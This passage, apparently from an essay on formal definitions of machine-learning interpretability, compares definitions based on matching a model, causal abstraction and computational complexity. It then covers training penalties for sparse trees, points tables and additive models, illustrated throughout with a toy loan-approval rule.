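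This captures the "degree" in Miller's definition and makes interpretability relative to a particular person. But f_A(x) is the person's own answer, which she can give without knowing anything about the model. A neural network that always recognizes cats would therefore be perfectly interpretable by anyone who recognizes cats. If the network mistook a cat for a toaster, it would by definition not be interpretable on that picture, even if an engineer could explain exactly what had gone wrong.

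Pan and Zhang's second definition partly solves this problem by also comparing the steps. Every intermediate result in the model must match one in the person's reasoning, in the same order and within the tolerance. The person may have extra steps, so A can understand B without B understanding A. For example, a network might recognize a handwritten 4 from an angled stroke and a vertical line that crosses it. Someone who sees the 4 as those two strokes matches the network, but someone who sees it as a vertical stroke and a plus sign does not.

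Matching steps is closer to understanding the cause, since the steps produce the decision, but it seems too strict. A person who adds up the lender's points gets the same running totals as the table. Another person who follows the small decision tree gets all eight decisions right and can give good reasons for them, but she never calculates a total, so the table would not be interpretable to her.

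Nobody can calculate u for a real person this way. Pan and Zhang admit that people may recognize an object in infinitely many ways, some of them unconscious, and that nobody knows how to write these down as formulas. In practice, they show a user what each intermediate value responds to and ask whether it corresponds to a meaningful concept. The formula is exact, but the user's opinion has to replace one of its two functions.

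### Improvement of a target

An older definition compares a person with her earlier self. Dhurandhar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, call a procedure δ-interpretable for a target if the information it provides reduces the target's error enough:

e(after) ≤ δ × e(before)

The target is whoever or whatever receives the information, and e is the target's expected error on cases drawn from a chosen distribution. This δ is a ratio rather than a tolerance, and lower values are better. Tomsett and colleagues believed this was the first quantifiable formal definition of interpretability.

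Suppose an applicant assumes the lender refuses everybody. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, she is wrong about three of them, an error of 0.375. The lender then tells her it refuses people who have missed a payment. Now she is wrong about one kind, an error of 0.125, so δ is one third. If the lender sent her the whole points table instead, her error and δ would both fall to zero.

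Another applicant might already suspect that missed payments lead to refusal. The lender's short explanation would not improve her predictions, so her δ would be 1. The definition therefore measures how much an explanation adds to what a person knows, not how well she ends up understanding the decision. This gives an odd result for someone who already predicts every decision correctly. Her error is zero before and after reading a blank page, so the page meets the definition for any δ, including 0, which is a perfect score.

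Dhurandhar and colleagues also define a complex model as δ-interpretable if some procedure can extract information from it and reduce the target's error by the required factor. This definition is lenient because the procedure need only exist. A lender's neural network could qualify because a good explanation of it is possible, even if every explanation the lender sends is useless.

The formula doesn't specify what the target predicts. If applicants predict the lender's decisions, the definition measures something like Kim and colleagues' idea of interpretability. If loan officers predict which borrowers will repay, the lender could reduce their errors just by giving them the network's risk score for each applicant, which they could copy without learning why any score was high.

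*TIP* (2017), which restates the definition, describes a human as the most obvious target but also allows a linear model, a decision tree or any other simple model whose individual decisions people can explain. The improved target must come from the same hypothesis class as the original, meaning the set of models a learning algorithm can choose from, so a small decision tree can't improve by becoming a neural network. Using a simple model as the target makes the measure easy to compute, but the measure then shows how much that model has learned, and researchers would still have to find out whether people learn from the same information.

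### How hard a model is to question

Another approach leaves people out entirely and considers how much work a computer has to do to answer questions about a decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no, as in the loan rule. Three of their questions are:

- What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision?
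- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are?
- If some facts are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to a given decision?

For the applicant with heavy debts and a new job, the smallest change is one fact. Her smallest sufficient reason is both facts, because together they guarantee a refusal and neither does so alone. For the applicant with all three facts against her, the smallest change is two facts, but the missed payment alone is a sufficient reason. On the third question, if an applicant has heavy debts, three of the four possible combinations of her other facts lead to refusal.

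The definition compares whole classes of models. Let Q(C) be the problem of answering question Q for any model in class C. Then C₁ is strictly more interpretable than C₂ with respect to Q if

Q(C₁) is in K₁, Q(C₂) is hard for K₂, and K₁ ⊊ K₂

where K₁ and K₂ are complexity classes, which group problems by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. In words, the question must belong to an easier group for the first class of models than for the second. Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time usually stay manageable as they grow. For NP-complete problems, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

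Barceló and colleagues compared three classes of models. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and checks the total against a threshold, as the lender's points table does. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin. A multilayer perceptron is an ordinary neural network with several layers.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
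|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (harder than NP) |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete (similar to NP) |
| Count the combinations | Polynomial time | #P-complete (a hard counting class) | #P-complete |

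The first two questions are easy to answer for a perceptron because each fact changes the score by a fixed amount. To find the smallest change, a computer ranks the facts by how strongly they favor the decision, then reverses them in that order until the decision changes. For the applicant with 4 points, it would reverse the missed payment first, and then the debts or the new job. This method doesn't work in a multilayer network, where the effect of one fact can depend on all the others.

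The result for decision diagrams is more surprising, because it holds even for ordinary decision trees. Listing the answers along the path to a decision gives a sufficient reason, but a shorter one may exist. In the lender's small tree, the applicant with heavy debts and a new job is refused after three answers, the first of which is that she has not missed a payment. That answer is unnecessary, since the lender would have refused her even if she had missed one. Finding this out requires checking the other branch of the tree, and a large tree may have far too many branches to compare.

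These results support the common view that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks, except that exact counting is as hard for perceptrons as for neural networks. Counting becomes manageable for perceptrons if the weights are small whole numbers, like the lender's points. Whether trees or linear models are more interpretable depends on the question asked, which is consistent with Räz's failure to find a common scale for them.

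Barceló and colleagues also used a finer theory of complexity to compare neural networks of different depths. They proved that, for the smallest change, networks with 3t + 3 layers are more interpretable than networks with 9t + 27 layers, for every positive whole number t. When t = 1, the comparison is between 6 layers and 36. The proof covers networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, and it depends on an unproved assumption about complexity classes.

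Later research has extended this approach to other questions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares explanations of single decisions with explanations of a whole model. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) studies what could have been different without changing the outcome. For instance, the lender could tell an applicant with a missed payment that it would have refused her even with no debts. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers explanations that have to hold only for realistic inputs. This restriction can change which explanations are valid, as well as how hard they are to find. If every applicant with a new job also had heavy debts, a new job would be a sufficient reason for refusal by itself, although the points table alone doesn't imply it.

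Of the definitions so far, this one captures causes best. If the smallest change is a single fact, that fact is a but-for cause. Otherwise, the smallest change is the shortest list of facts that would have to change to alter the decision. But the definition doesn't account for human understanding. A computer can quickly find the smallest change for a perceptron with 10,000 inputs, even if the answer is a list of 3,000 inputs, too long for anyone to read through. The definition also ranks classes of models by their worst cases, so a network with three inputs belongs to the hardest class in the table, even though one could answer every question about it by trying all eight combinations of input values.

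Barceló and colleagues claim only that their definition can be compared with what people already believe, not that it is the right one. I think it also limits the other definitions, because if no computer can find the cause of a decision in a reasonable time, the lender can't explain it to anyone.

### Translating between the model and the user

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, bring the person back. They call a model m interpretable for a user h, through a translation τ, if for every input x

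τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Under inference equivariance, a model is interpretable for a user if two ways of getting from an application to a decision in words always give the same decision. One is to run the model and translate its output into words. The other is to translate the application into words and let the user work out the decision. Unlike Pan and Zhang's first definition, this one makes the translation explicit, so the model and the user can describe the same applicant differently.

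In the lender's computer, the applicant with heavy debts and a new job might be (0, 1, 1), and the model's output 1, which translates as "refuse". Translated first, her record becomes "no missed payment, heavy debts, new job". A user who has read the points table infers a refusal. A user who has been told only that the lender refuses people with a missed payment infers a loan. With eight kinds of applicant, one can check them all:

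| Missed payment | Heavy debts | New job | Model's output, translated | Inferred from the points table | Inferred from the short explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Lend | Lend | Lend |
| No | No | Yes | Lend | Lend | Lend |
| No | Yes | No | Lend | Lend | Lend |
| No | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | **Lend** |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
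| Yes | Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The model is fully interpretable for the first user and partially interpretable for the second, for whom the two routes agree on seven of the eight rows. Barbiero and colleagues regard interpretability as a spectrum, which matches the word "degree" in Miller's definition.

A check like this soon becomes impossible because every new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of rows. Ten facts require 1,024 rows. A picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels requires 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years. Checking only the pictures in the training data would be quick, but it wouldn't guarantee agreement on any others.

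Concepts can make the table smaller. Suppose the lender's model reads a scanned form of 100 pixels with three boxes, one for each fact about the applicant. A speck of dust in the margin changes a pixel but not the decision. If the decision depends on the picture only through the three boxes, one can replace 2^100 rows of pixels with eight rows of concepts. More generally, the table shrinks from 2^D rows for D pixels to 2^K rows for K concepts. The condition is that once the concepts are known, no pixel provides any further information about the output:

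I(Y; X_j | C) = 0 for every pixel X_j

where I measures shared information, Y is the output and C the set of concepts. One check then covers every picture that has the same concepts.

A table for 30 concepts would still need about a billion rows. Barbiero and colleagues therefore also recommend splitting the decision into small steps with few inputs each. A decision based on 20 concepts needs a table of 1,048,576 rows. If that decision is a chain of 19 steps with two inputs each, it needs 19 tables of four rows, or 76 rows in total.

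However, the smaller table starts from the concepts, so it covers the step from "box ticked" to "refuse" but not the step from pixels to "box ticked". If the model classifies a coffee stain as a missed payment, every row can be correct while the applicant gets the wrong decision and the wrong reason. Ruling that out completely would require going back to the pictures.

The translation can also be wrong even when the user's inferences agree with the model's decisions. Suppose a developer swaps the labels for heavy debts and a new job. Because each fact scores 1 point, the user will still infer all eight decisions correctly. But consider an applicant who has heavy debts and has held her job for ten years. The user would think she has low debts and a new job, and would warn her that she could lose the loan by running up debts. She already has heavy debts, and would lose the loan if she changed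 jobs.

Barbiero and colleagues discuss a similar example and call it a reasoning shortcut. They say a sound translation must preserve concepts, so that "heavy debts" describes the same people before and after translation. But when several sets of labels fit the data equally well, agreement can't show which set is right, so someone has to fix the labels during training or check them afterwards.

This weakens Barbiero and colleagues' claim that their definition also covers Miller's. They argue that the concepts and parameters that determine a model's output include all its direct causes, so a user who can work out the output from these understands the causes. The user with the swapped labels can work out the output for every applicant, but he is wrong about which fact is which. Their definition is mainly about predicting results, like the one by Kim and colleagues that they wanted to formalize,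 though it drops the requirement that the user be quick.

### Matching interventions inside the network

A more direct way to include causes is to change something inside the model and see what happens. In causal abstraction, a simple account of a network counts as correct if changing a step in the account has the same effect as the matching change inside the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the condition as

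τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the simpler account, i is a change to the network, and ω(i) is the matching change to the account. "Run" carries out the whole calculation, and τ translates the network's values into the account's. Changing the network, running it and translating its values should give the same result as making the matching change to the account and running that.

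Suppose the lender replaces its table with a small neural network that makes the same decisions. A researcher suspects that the network first adds up the points for missed payments and debts, and then adds the point for a new job. She picks one applicant whose only problem is a new job and another whose only problem is heavy debts. Each has 1 point, so the lender accepts both. She then runs the network on the first applicant, but sets the part that supposedly holds the subtotal to the value it had for the second. If she is right, the total becomes 1 + 1 = 2 and the network refuses the loan. Her account passes the test if enough of these swaps turn out as she predicts.

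These swaps, called interchange interventions, test more than the final decisions. A network that had memorized the decision for each of the eight kinds of applicant would make the same decisions but might have no subtotal to swap.

Trained networks rarely keep each step of a computation in its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A pair of different shapes and a pair of different faces would count as alike. The natural method is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results. In earlier research, no group of neurons matched these intermediate results. The researchers found them only after rotating the network's internal values, a simple kind of translation that describes the values along new axes, each mixing several neurons.

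Causal abstraction captures the "cause" in Miller's definition better than the other proposals, because it covers the steps inside the model as well as its inputs. But it doesn't require that a person be able to understand them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which uses causal abstraction to define a faithful interpretation, notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one.

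### When almost any account fits

The translation is the bigger problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it if researchers may use any reversible translation. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input, every layer can still lead to any output, and the network has room for the algorithm's steps.

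A network that meets the conditions for the loan rule would then implement both the points table and the decision tree. But for the applicant with all three facts against her, the debts are part of a cause in the table and not in the tree, so a definition that both accounts satisfy doesn't determine what caused her refusal.

Sutter and colleagues then showed that computers can learn such translations in practice. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm first determines the order of the names and then uses it to pick the right one. With a complicated enough translation, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models with random weights. The largest model started to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps,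 but the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly from the start.

A model with random weights has no method for choosing the name, but it preserves most of the information in the sentence. A powerful translation can therefore apparently compute the answer itself and insert it into the model. In that case, the researchers have learned what the translation does and very little about the model.

One response is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. In the same experiments, the fit with a linear translation rose roughly in step with the largest model's performance, as one would hope. But nobody has shown that networks store everything in such a simple form. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts in more complicated ways, which a linear translation would miss. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no pretrained large language model that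 stored a step in an algorithm in such a complicated way.

Simple translations can also mislead, because they can connect two unrelated things, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Parasite Features*. Suppose one direction in the lender's network records whether an applicant was born on a Tuesday, which the network never uses, and another direction pushes the decision towards refusal. A translation can define a variable halfway between the two directions. If a researcher swaps this variable between an applicant born on a Tuesday and one born on a Wednesday, she also moves the network towards or away from refusal. This may change the decision, and she might wrongly conclude that the day of birth causes refusals.

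She could expose this mistake by changing the date on an application, which would make no difference. Such a mistake is harder to catch when the account is plausible. The researchers' main example is Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. People carry a one when the last digits add up to more than 9, so the model might do the same. Using a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers found a variable that behaved like the carried one. Replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should lower the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps like this generally worked. But when they deleted the two dimensions that contained the variable, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% after deleting two random dimensions. The variable could control the answer, but the model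 seemed to add almost as well without it. The researchers add that models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.

A second reply is that a good account should also work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that their powerful translation failed when the test sentences contained names it had not been trained on. Their theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new cases. Geiger and colleagues overstate the problem when they report that even powerful networks couldn't learn the translations. That was true of only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the pairs task, and the fit was nearly perfect for the other two.

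Geiger and colleagues' main reply, which doesn't depend on this, is that a network implements every algorithm that fits it, in a minimal sense, because a researcher can use the translation to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do in situations they haven't seen, and a contrived translation is unlikely to help. For example, a child who matches pairs of shapes and faces by comparing relations should also be able to match pairs of arrows. If she can't, the account of her method was wrong or too broad.

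This seems right for scientists who study what a network can do in general. It helps less with Miller's definition, which is about the cause of one decision. Geiger and colleagues say that for a single, precisely defined behavior, it is hard to see what anyone could need beyond an account that fits. They add that people are rarely in this position, but a rejected applicant almost exactly is. The lender has only eight kinds of applicant, so once a researcher has tested them all, she has no new ones to help her choose between the table and the tree.

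Barbiero and colleagues face the same difficulty but present it positively. They write that any function is interpretable in principle, given a translation and a user that make the two routes agree. They compare this to scientists forming hypotheses about something unknown until they can explain it, and add that not every user will find every function easy to understand.

Some translations, however, leave the user nothing to understand. The lender could translate each application as "will be refused" or "will be accepted", and the user could repeat it. The two routes would then agree for any model, including a secret network with a million coefficients. Requiring concepts doesn't obviously prevent this, since "will be refused" is a concept, contains all the information relevant to the decision and shrinks the table to two rows. Its flaw is that nobody can tell whether it applies to an application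 without running the model first, which the formula allows.

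## Penalties and constraints in the training objective

Designers can try to make models easier to understand without first having a formal definition of interpretability. They choose a measurable property that they expect to help people follow the model, such as a small number of questions, and have the learning algorithm search for accurate models with that property. This is one way to follow Miller's suggestion of making human understanding a criterion in the computation.

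In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues write the task as

minimize over f in F: (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

Here f is a candidate model, and F is the hypothesis class the algorithm searches. Each zᵢ is one of n training examples, such as a past loan and whether the borrower repaid it, so the first term is the average training loss. The interpretability penalty increases as the model gets harder to follow, and C sets its weight relative to the loss. The interpretability constraint is a condition that every acceptable model must meet.

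A penalty allows a more complex model if the gain in accuracy is large enough, whereas a constraint rules it out regardless of the gain. If the lender adds a penalty of 0.005 for each question, the algorithm will add a fourth question when it prevents enough mistakes to outweigh the penalty. If the lender allows at most three questions, the algorithm will never add a fourth, however many mistakes it would prevent. Choosing a hypothesis class is also a constraint, since a lender that considers only points tables has ruled out neural networks before training starts.

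The formula resembles an older one with a different purpose. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) explains that many algorithms minimize the loss plus a measure of complexity to prevent overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in the training data and then does worse on new cases. Such a penalty may not make the model easier to understand. One common penalty keeps a neural network's weights close to zero, but shrinking a million weights doesn't make them easier to read.

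### Choosing between three trees

For decision trees, Rudin and Carlson use the share of wrong decisions as the loss and charge C for each leaf, which is an endpoint where the tree gives its answer. Suppose the lender has three candidate trees:

| Tree | Error | Total at C = 0 | Total at C = 0.001 | Total at C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 leaves | 12% | 0.120 | 0.124 | **0.160** |
| 8 leaves | 10% | 0.100 | **0.108** | 0.180 |
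| 30 leaves | 9% | **0.090** | 0.120 | 0.390 |

Without a penalty, the 30-leaf tree has the lowest total. With a penalty of C = 0.001 per leaf, the 8-leaf tree does, and at C = 0.01 the 4-leaf tree does. With 1,000 past loans, C = 0.001 means that the lender will accept one more wrong decision to remove one leaf, and C = 0.01 means that it will accept ten.

The exact value of C often doesn't matter much. The 8-leaf tree minimizes the objective at any value between about 0.00045 and 0.005. But a very high C makes the model useless, even though it is easy to understand. If a quarter of past borrowers failed to repay and C is above about 0.043, the tree that minimizes the objective has a single leaf and lends to everybody.

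A size limit can select a tree that no value of C would select. Suppose there is also a 6-leaf tree with an error of 11.5%. Its penalized error is lower than the 4-leaf tree's only if C is below 0.0025, and lower than the 8-leaf tree's only if C is above 0.0075. No value of C meets both conditions, so the penalty never selects the 6-leaf tree. But it is the most accurate tree with at most six leaves, so a lender whose form has room for six leaves would want it.

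According to Rudin and colleagues, designers can choose C by cross-validation or by asking how much accuracy the user would give up for a simpler model. In cross-validation, they repeatedly train on part of the data with different values of C and keep the value that gives the best predictions on the rest. This suits a lender that wants to avoid overfitting, but it doesn't take into account how many leaves an applicant can follow. Asking the user is more direct, though few people know how many more wrong decisions they would accept to have one fewer leaf.

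*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) suggests a way to avoid this problem for points tables. The designer sets C to a tiny value, limits the table to one feature, then two, then three, and trains the best table of each size. The lender can then see how much each extra feature improves the predictions before choosing a table.

### Few non-zero weights

In a linear model, a feature with a weight of zero has no effect, so a simple penalty is the number of nonzero weights, called L0. The loan rule has an L0 of 3.

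L0, the number of nonzero weights, is hard to minimize. There are usually too many possible selections of features to try them all, and because the count changes in jumps, the algorithm has no slope to follow towards a better selection. Many algorithms therefore use L1, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. L1 falls gradually as a weight shrinks, and it can push the weights of weak features to exactly zero.

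But L1 penalizes large weights as well as extra ones. Halving the lender's points from 2, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.5 and 0.5 would cut L1 from 4 to 2, although applicants would still have three questions to answer. If a designer sets C high enough to leave only a few features, the weights of those features shrink too, and become too small to reflect how much the features matter. Rudin and colleagues warn that solutions get worse as L1 makes them sparser.

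A zero weight rules out a feature as a cause of the decision. If time in the job has zero weight, no refusal depended on it, and an applicant can be sure of this without knowing any of the other weights. This helps applicants understand the decision, especially if they suspect that a particular fact counted against them.

A feature missing from the model may still be relevant to loan repayment. When two features nearly always go together, as savings and time in the job might, including both may improve predictions too little to offset the added penalty. Small chance variations in the data may then determine which one the algorithm keeps.

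### Small whole-number points

Doctors, courts and lenders have used points tables for decades. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives 2 points for a past stroke and 1 each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. A panel of experts chose these factors and their points. Ustun and Rudin designed an algorithm to learn such tables from data and called the resulting models RiskSLIM.

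Their model turns a score s into a risk with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the lender's table started at −2 instead of 0, an applicant with no points would have an estimated risk of 12%. The risk would be 27% with 1 point, 50% with 2, 73% with 3 and 88% with 4. The training objective is

average logistic loss + C × (number of features with non-zero points)

All points must be small whole numbers, for example between −5 and 5. Logistic loss is one of the smoother losses that take confidence into account.

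The algorithm uses branch and bound, which splits the possible tables into groups, such as those that give a missed payment at most 2 points and those that give it at least 3. For each group, it quickly calculates a value that the objective can't fall below. It does this by replacing the curved loss with straight lines or planes that touch the curve but never rise above it. If this value is worse than the objective value of the best table found so far, the algorithm discards the whole group. Once no groups remain, it has proved that no allowed table does better on the training data than the best one it found.

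The proof is useful even when the table performs badly, because it shows that the requirements were too strict. Designers who build a table by hand can't tell whether their method or their requirements caused the problem.

Users can add their own requirements. Ustun and Rudin's examples include using between five and ten features, including "male" or "female" but not both, splitting age at no more than three points, and keeping the rate of positive predictions in one group to at most 80% of the rate in another. The last requirement is about fairness rather than making the table easier to understand, but the algorithm handles it in the same way.

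A quicker method is to train an ordinary linear model and round its weights, but this can discard useful information. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of weights that begin 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the first feature no longer outweighs the second and third, and the fourth is dropped. Doubling the weights before rounding would give 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which keeps the first feature's larger weight and retains the fourth feature. FasterRisk tries many such multipliers and rounds the weights one at a time, checking the loss as it goes. It also limits the number of features directly, which avoids the bias from L1.

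FasterRisk produces a collection of tables that perform almost equally well. In one example, it learned two tables from the same data to estimate the risk that a breast lesion is malignant. Both consider whether the lesion's shape is irregular, two properties of its edge, and whether the patient is at least 60. The first also subtracts 2 points for an oval shape, while the second adds 1 point if the patient is at least 45. On new patients, they scored 0.853 and 0.859 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks malignant cases above benign ones.

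These tables are equally easy to read, but they can give different causes for the same patient's score. For example, an oval shape lowers the score in one table but doesn't affect it in the other. The Rashomon set is the set of models in a hypothesis class whose error is close to the lowest in that class. When several of these models are equally simple, a complexity penalty doesn't determine which one to use. Liu and colleagues leave that choice to users, who can pick the table that best fits what they know about the subject.

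A recent example is close to the loan rule. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, trained a table on public records of 150,000 borrowers to predict serious payment problems within two years:

| Fact about the borrower | Points |
|---|---|
| Is 52 or older | −2 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 10 times the share |
| Has at least 8 open credit lines and loans | 1 |
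| Has a real estate loan | −1 |
| Has been seriously late with a payment before | 9 |

The estimated risk is 2.8% for borrowers with up to 9 points and 14% for those with 10 to 14. Suppose a lender flags anyone with a risk above 10%. A 40-year-old has a past late payment (9 points) and uses 30% of her credit limit (3 points). The other rows don't apply to her, so she scores 12 and the lender flags her. She would score 3 without the late payment and 9 if she used none of her credit. Neither score would be flagged, so both facts are but-for causes. The records also included income and debt-to-income ratio, but the table uses neither, so they can't have caused the decision.

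Chi and Birbil also changed the loss. Their version rewards correct warnings and penalizes false alarms, with a penalty that depends on how much risk the lender will tolerate. At a threshold of 10%, the penalty for a false alarm is one-ninth of the reward for a correct warning. They also let designers require that a feature never count in a borrower's favor if experts already know that it raises the risk.

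Points tables show how much each fact counted toward a decision. By subtracting points, anyone can find the but-for causes, the facts without which the decision would have been different. The tables work less well when facts interact. A new job might be a warning sign in a 50-year-old but normal in a 22-year-old, yet a table gives both the same point unless it includes a question that combines age and time in the job.

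Researchers also disagree about what makes a table simple. *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (2025) requires whole numbers so that clinicians can add them in their heads. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes RiskSLIM and FasterRisk for not requiring every item to count for one point, as on a checklist. It also says that AutoScore, another popular method, can produce totals too large to remember easily. In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) instead measure simplicity by the number of rules, and report 60% fewer rules than AutoScore on classification tasks.

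These criteria can conflict. No checklist with one point for each of the lender's three facts would make the same decisions. If the lender refused people at 1 point, it would reject applicants whose only problem is heavy debts. If it refused them at 2, it would accept those whose only problem is a missed payment.

### The smallest accurate tree

Since the 1980s, most decision tree algorithms have built trees from the top down. They pick the question that best separates the training examples, do the same within each branch, and prune the tree at the end. They never replace a bad first question, so the tree can end up larger and less accurate than necessary.

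Newer algorithms search for the decision tree with the lowest sum of errors and a penalty for each leaf. On the Monk 2 dataset, a standard test problem, Rudin and colleagues compared CART, a classic top-down algorithm, with GOSDT, which minimizes this sum. CART's tree had 16 leaves and classified 69.4% of new cases correctly, while GOSDT's had nine leaves and classified 73.2% correctly.

GOSDT also uses branch and bound, and the penalty makes its search manageable. At C = 0.01, the lender's 4-leaf tree has a total of 0.16. The penalty alone is at least 0.16 for any tree with 16 or more leaves, so the algorithm can ignore all of those trees without counting their mistakes. It can also reject an unfinished tree if, for example, the tree already has six leaves and the ones it won't split further misjudge 100 of the 1,000 loans. The total would be at least 0.06 + 0.10, and splitting the other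 leaves would only add to the penalty. According to *Branches* (2024), GOSDT first explores the branch with the lowest such minimum. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a later version that speeds up the search with guesses from a larger model.

Decision trees of the same size can differ in how easy they are to understand. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) compares three 16-leaf trees for tic-tac-toe positions, each learned by a different algorithm. Their accuracy was 82.4%, 86.9% and 90.9%. The least accurate tree repeated earlier questions, so at least one leaf could not apply to any position. Someone reading a path through that tree might mistake a repeated question for a reason for the decision, although it had no effect.

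Sometimes the penalty removes complexity without increasing the error. The eight-leaf and four-leaf versions of the lender's points table have the same loss, so any penalty on leaves favors the smaller one. This simplification is difficult for larger trees. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) notes that finding the smallest tree that makes the same decisions as a given one is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast.

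A person can follow one short path in a tree and see a set of facts that led to the decision. But even the smallest tree can include an unnecessary fact on that path. For example, the path to a refusal may include a clean payment record, even though heavy debts and a new job were enough for the refusal.

The penalty also doesn't distinguish between trees of the same size. After testing for missed payments, the lender's tree could test debts and then the job, or the job and then debts. Both versions have four leaves and make the same decisions. An applicant with no missed payments, low debts and a long-held job gets her loan because of her debts in one version and because of her job in the other.

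One response is to list every tree whose total is within a chosen percentage of the best, using a method described in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025). If the lender chose 15% and C = 0.001, the limit would be 0.108 × 1.15 = 0.124, just enough to include all three trees in the example above. The lender could then look for the one its staff find clearest, although with many features the list could be far too long for anyone to read.

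Numbers such as age or income also make trees harder to optimize. Most of the optimizing algorithms accept only yes-or-no facts, so someone first has to turn age into questions such as "over 30?" and "over 31?". Using every possible cutoff makes the search much larger, but using only a few may leave out the best one.

### Curves and directions

Generalized additive models avoid cutoffs by giving each feature its own curve:

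g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each f is a curve for one feature, and g converts the outcome to a scale on which the effects add up. Instead of 1 point for debts above 40% of income, the lender could use a curve that rises slowly up to 30% and steeply after that. Designers usually add a penalty for the number of curves, how much they bend, or both.

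People can plot each curve to see how the model uses that feature at every value, which a table with a single cutoff can't show. An applicant could read from the chart how much her debts added to her risk. Researchers have used these models to find strange patterns in medical data, including the low predicted risk for pneumonia patients with asthma.

An additive model's curves are hard to interpret if there are too many to look at, or if several features matter only in combination. These models can include pairs of features, shown as heat maps, but rarely larger combinations. A smoothness penalty can also hide a real pattern. Rudin and colleagues describe a model in which the risk of death jumped around retirement age. The penalty would tend to flatten that jump, even though it might be the most informative part of the chart.

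Designers can also require a monotonic effect, meaning that as a feature rises, the output either never falls or never rises. One way is to build the curve from steps that can only go up. For example, the lender could add half a point to an applicant's risk score when debts pass 20% of income, another half at 40% and a whole point at 60%. The algorithm chooses the size of each step, which can be zero but not negative, so more debt can never lower the score.

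With this constraint, people can know the direction of a cause's effect without seeing the curve. If the lender promises that the effect is monotonic, an applicant knows that, all else equal, paying off debts can't hurt her, but she doesn't know whether it will help enough to get her the loan.

Monotonicity constraints that force a model to match what experts already believe make it harder to discover where the experts or the data are wrong. If a hospital had required asthma to raise the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, as doctors would expect, the model would have looked more sensible, but researchers might never have noticed that the data left out the extra treatment that asthma patients received.

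### A list of requirements for insurance

*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) defines an interpretable pricing model as one that follows requirements specific to the field, so that people can easily understand the "cause and effect within the model". This definition is closer to Miller's than most, although it concerns the whole model rather than a single decision.

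They started from the general objective and added a separate penalty for each property they wanted to encourage. They built other requirements into the form of the model or met them before the final training:

| Requirement | How the model meets it |
|---|---|
| People can see the effect of each feature | Each feature has its own small neural network, whose output they can plot |
| People can see interactions | Only pairs of features may interact, and each pair has its own network |
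| People can rank features by importance | Researchers measure how much each curve varies |
| Few features | A selection procedure removes weak ones before the final training |
| Effects in the expected direction | A constraint on the curve |
| Smooth effects | A penalty for bending |

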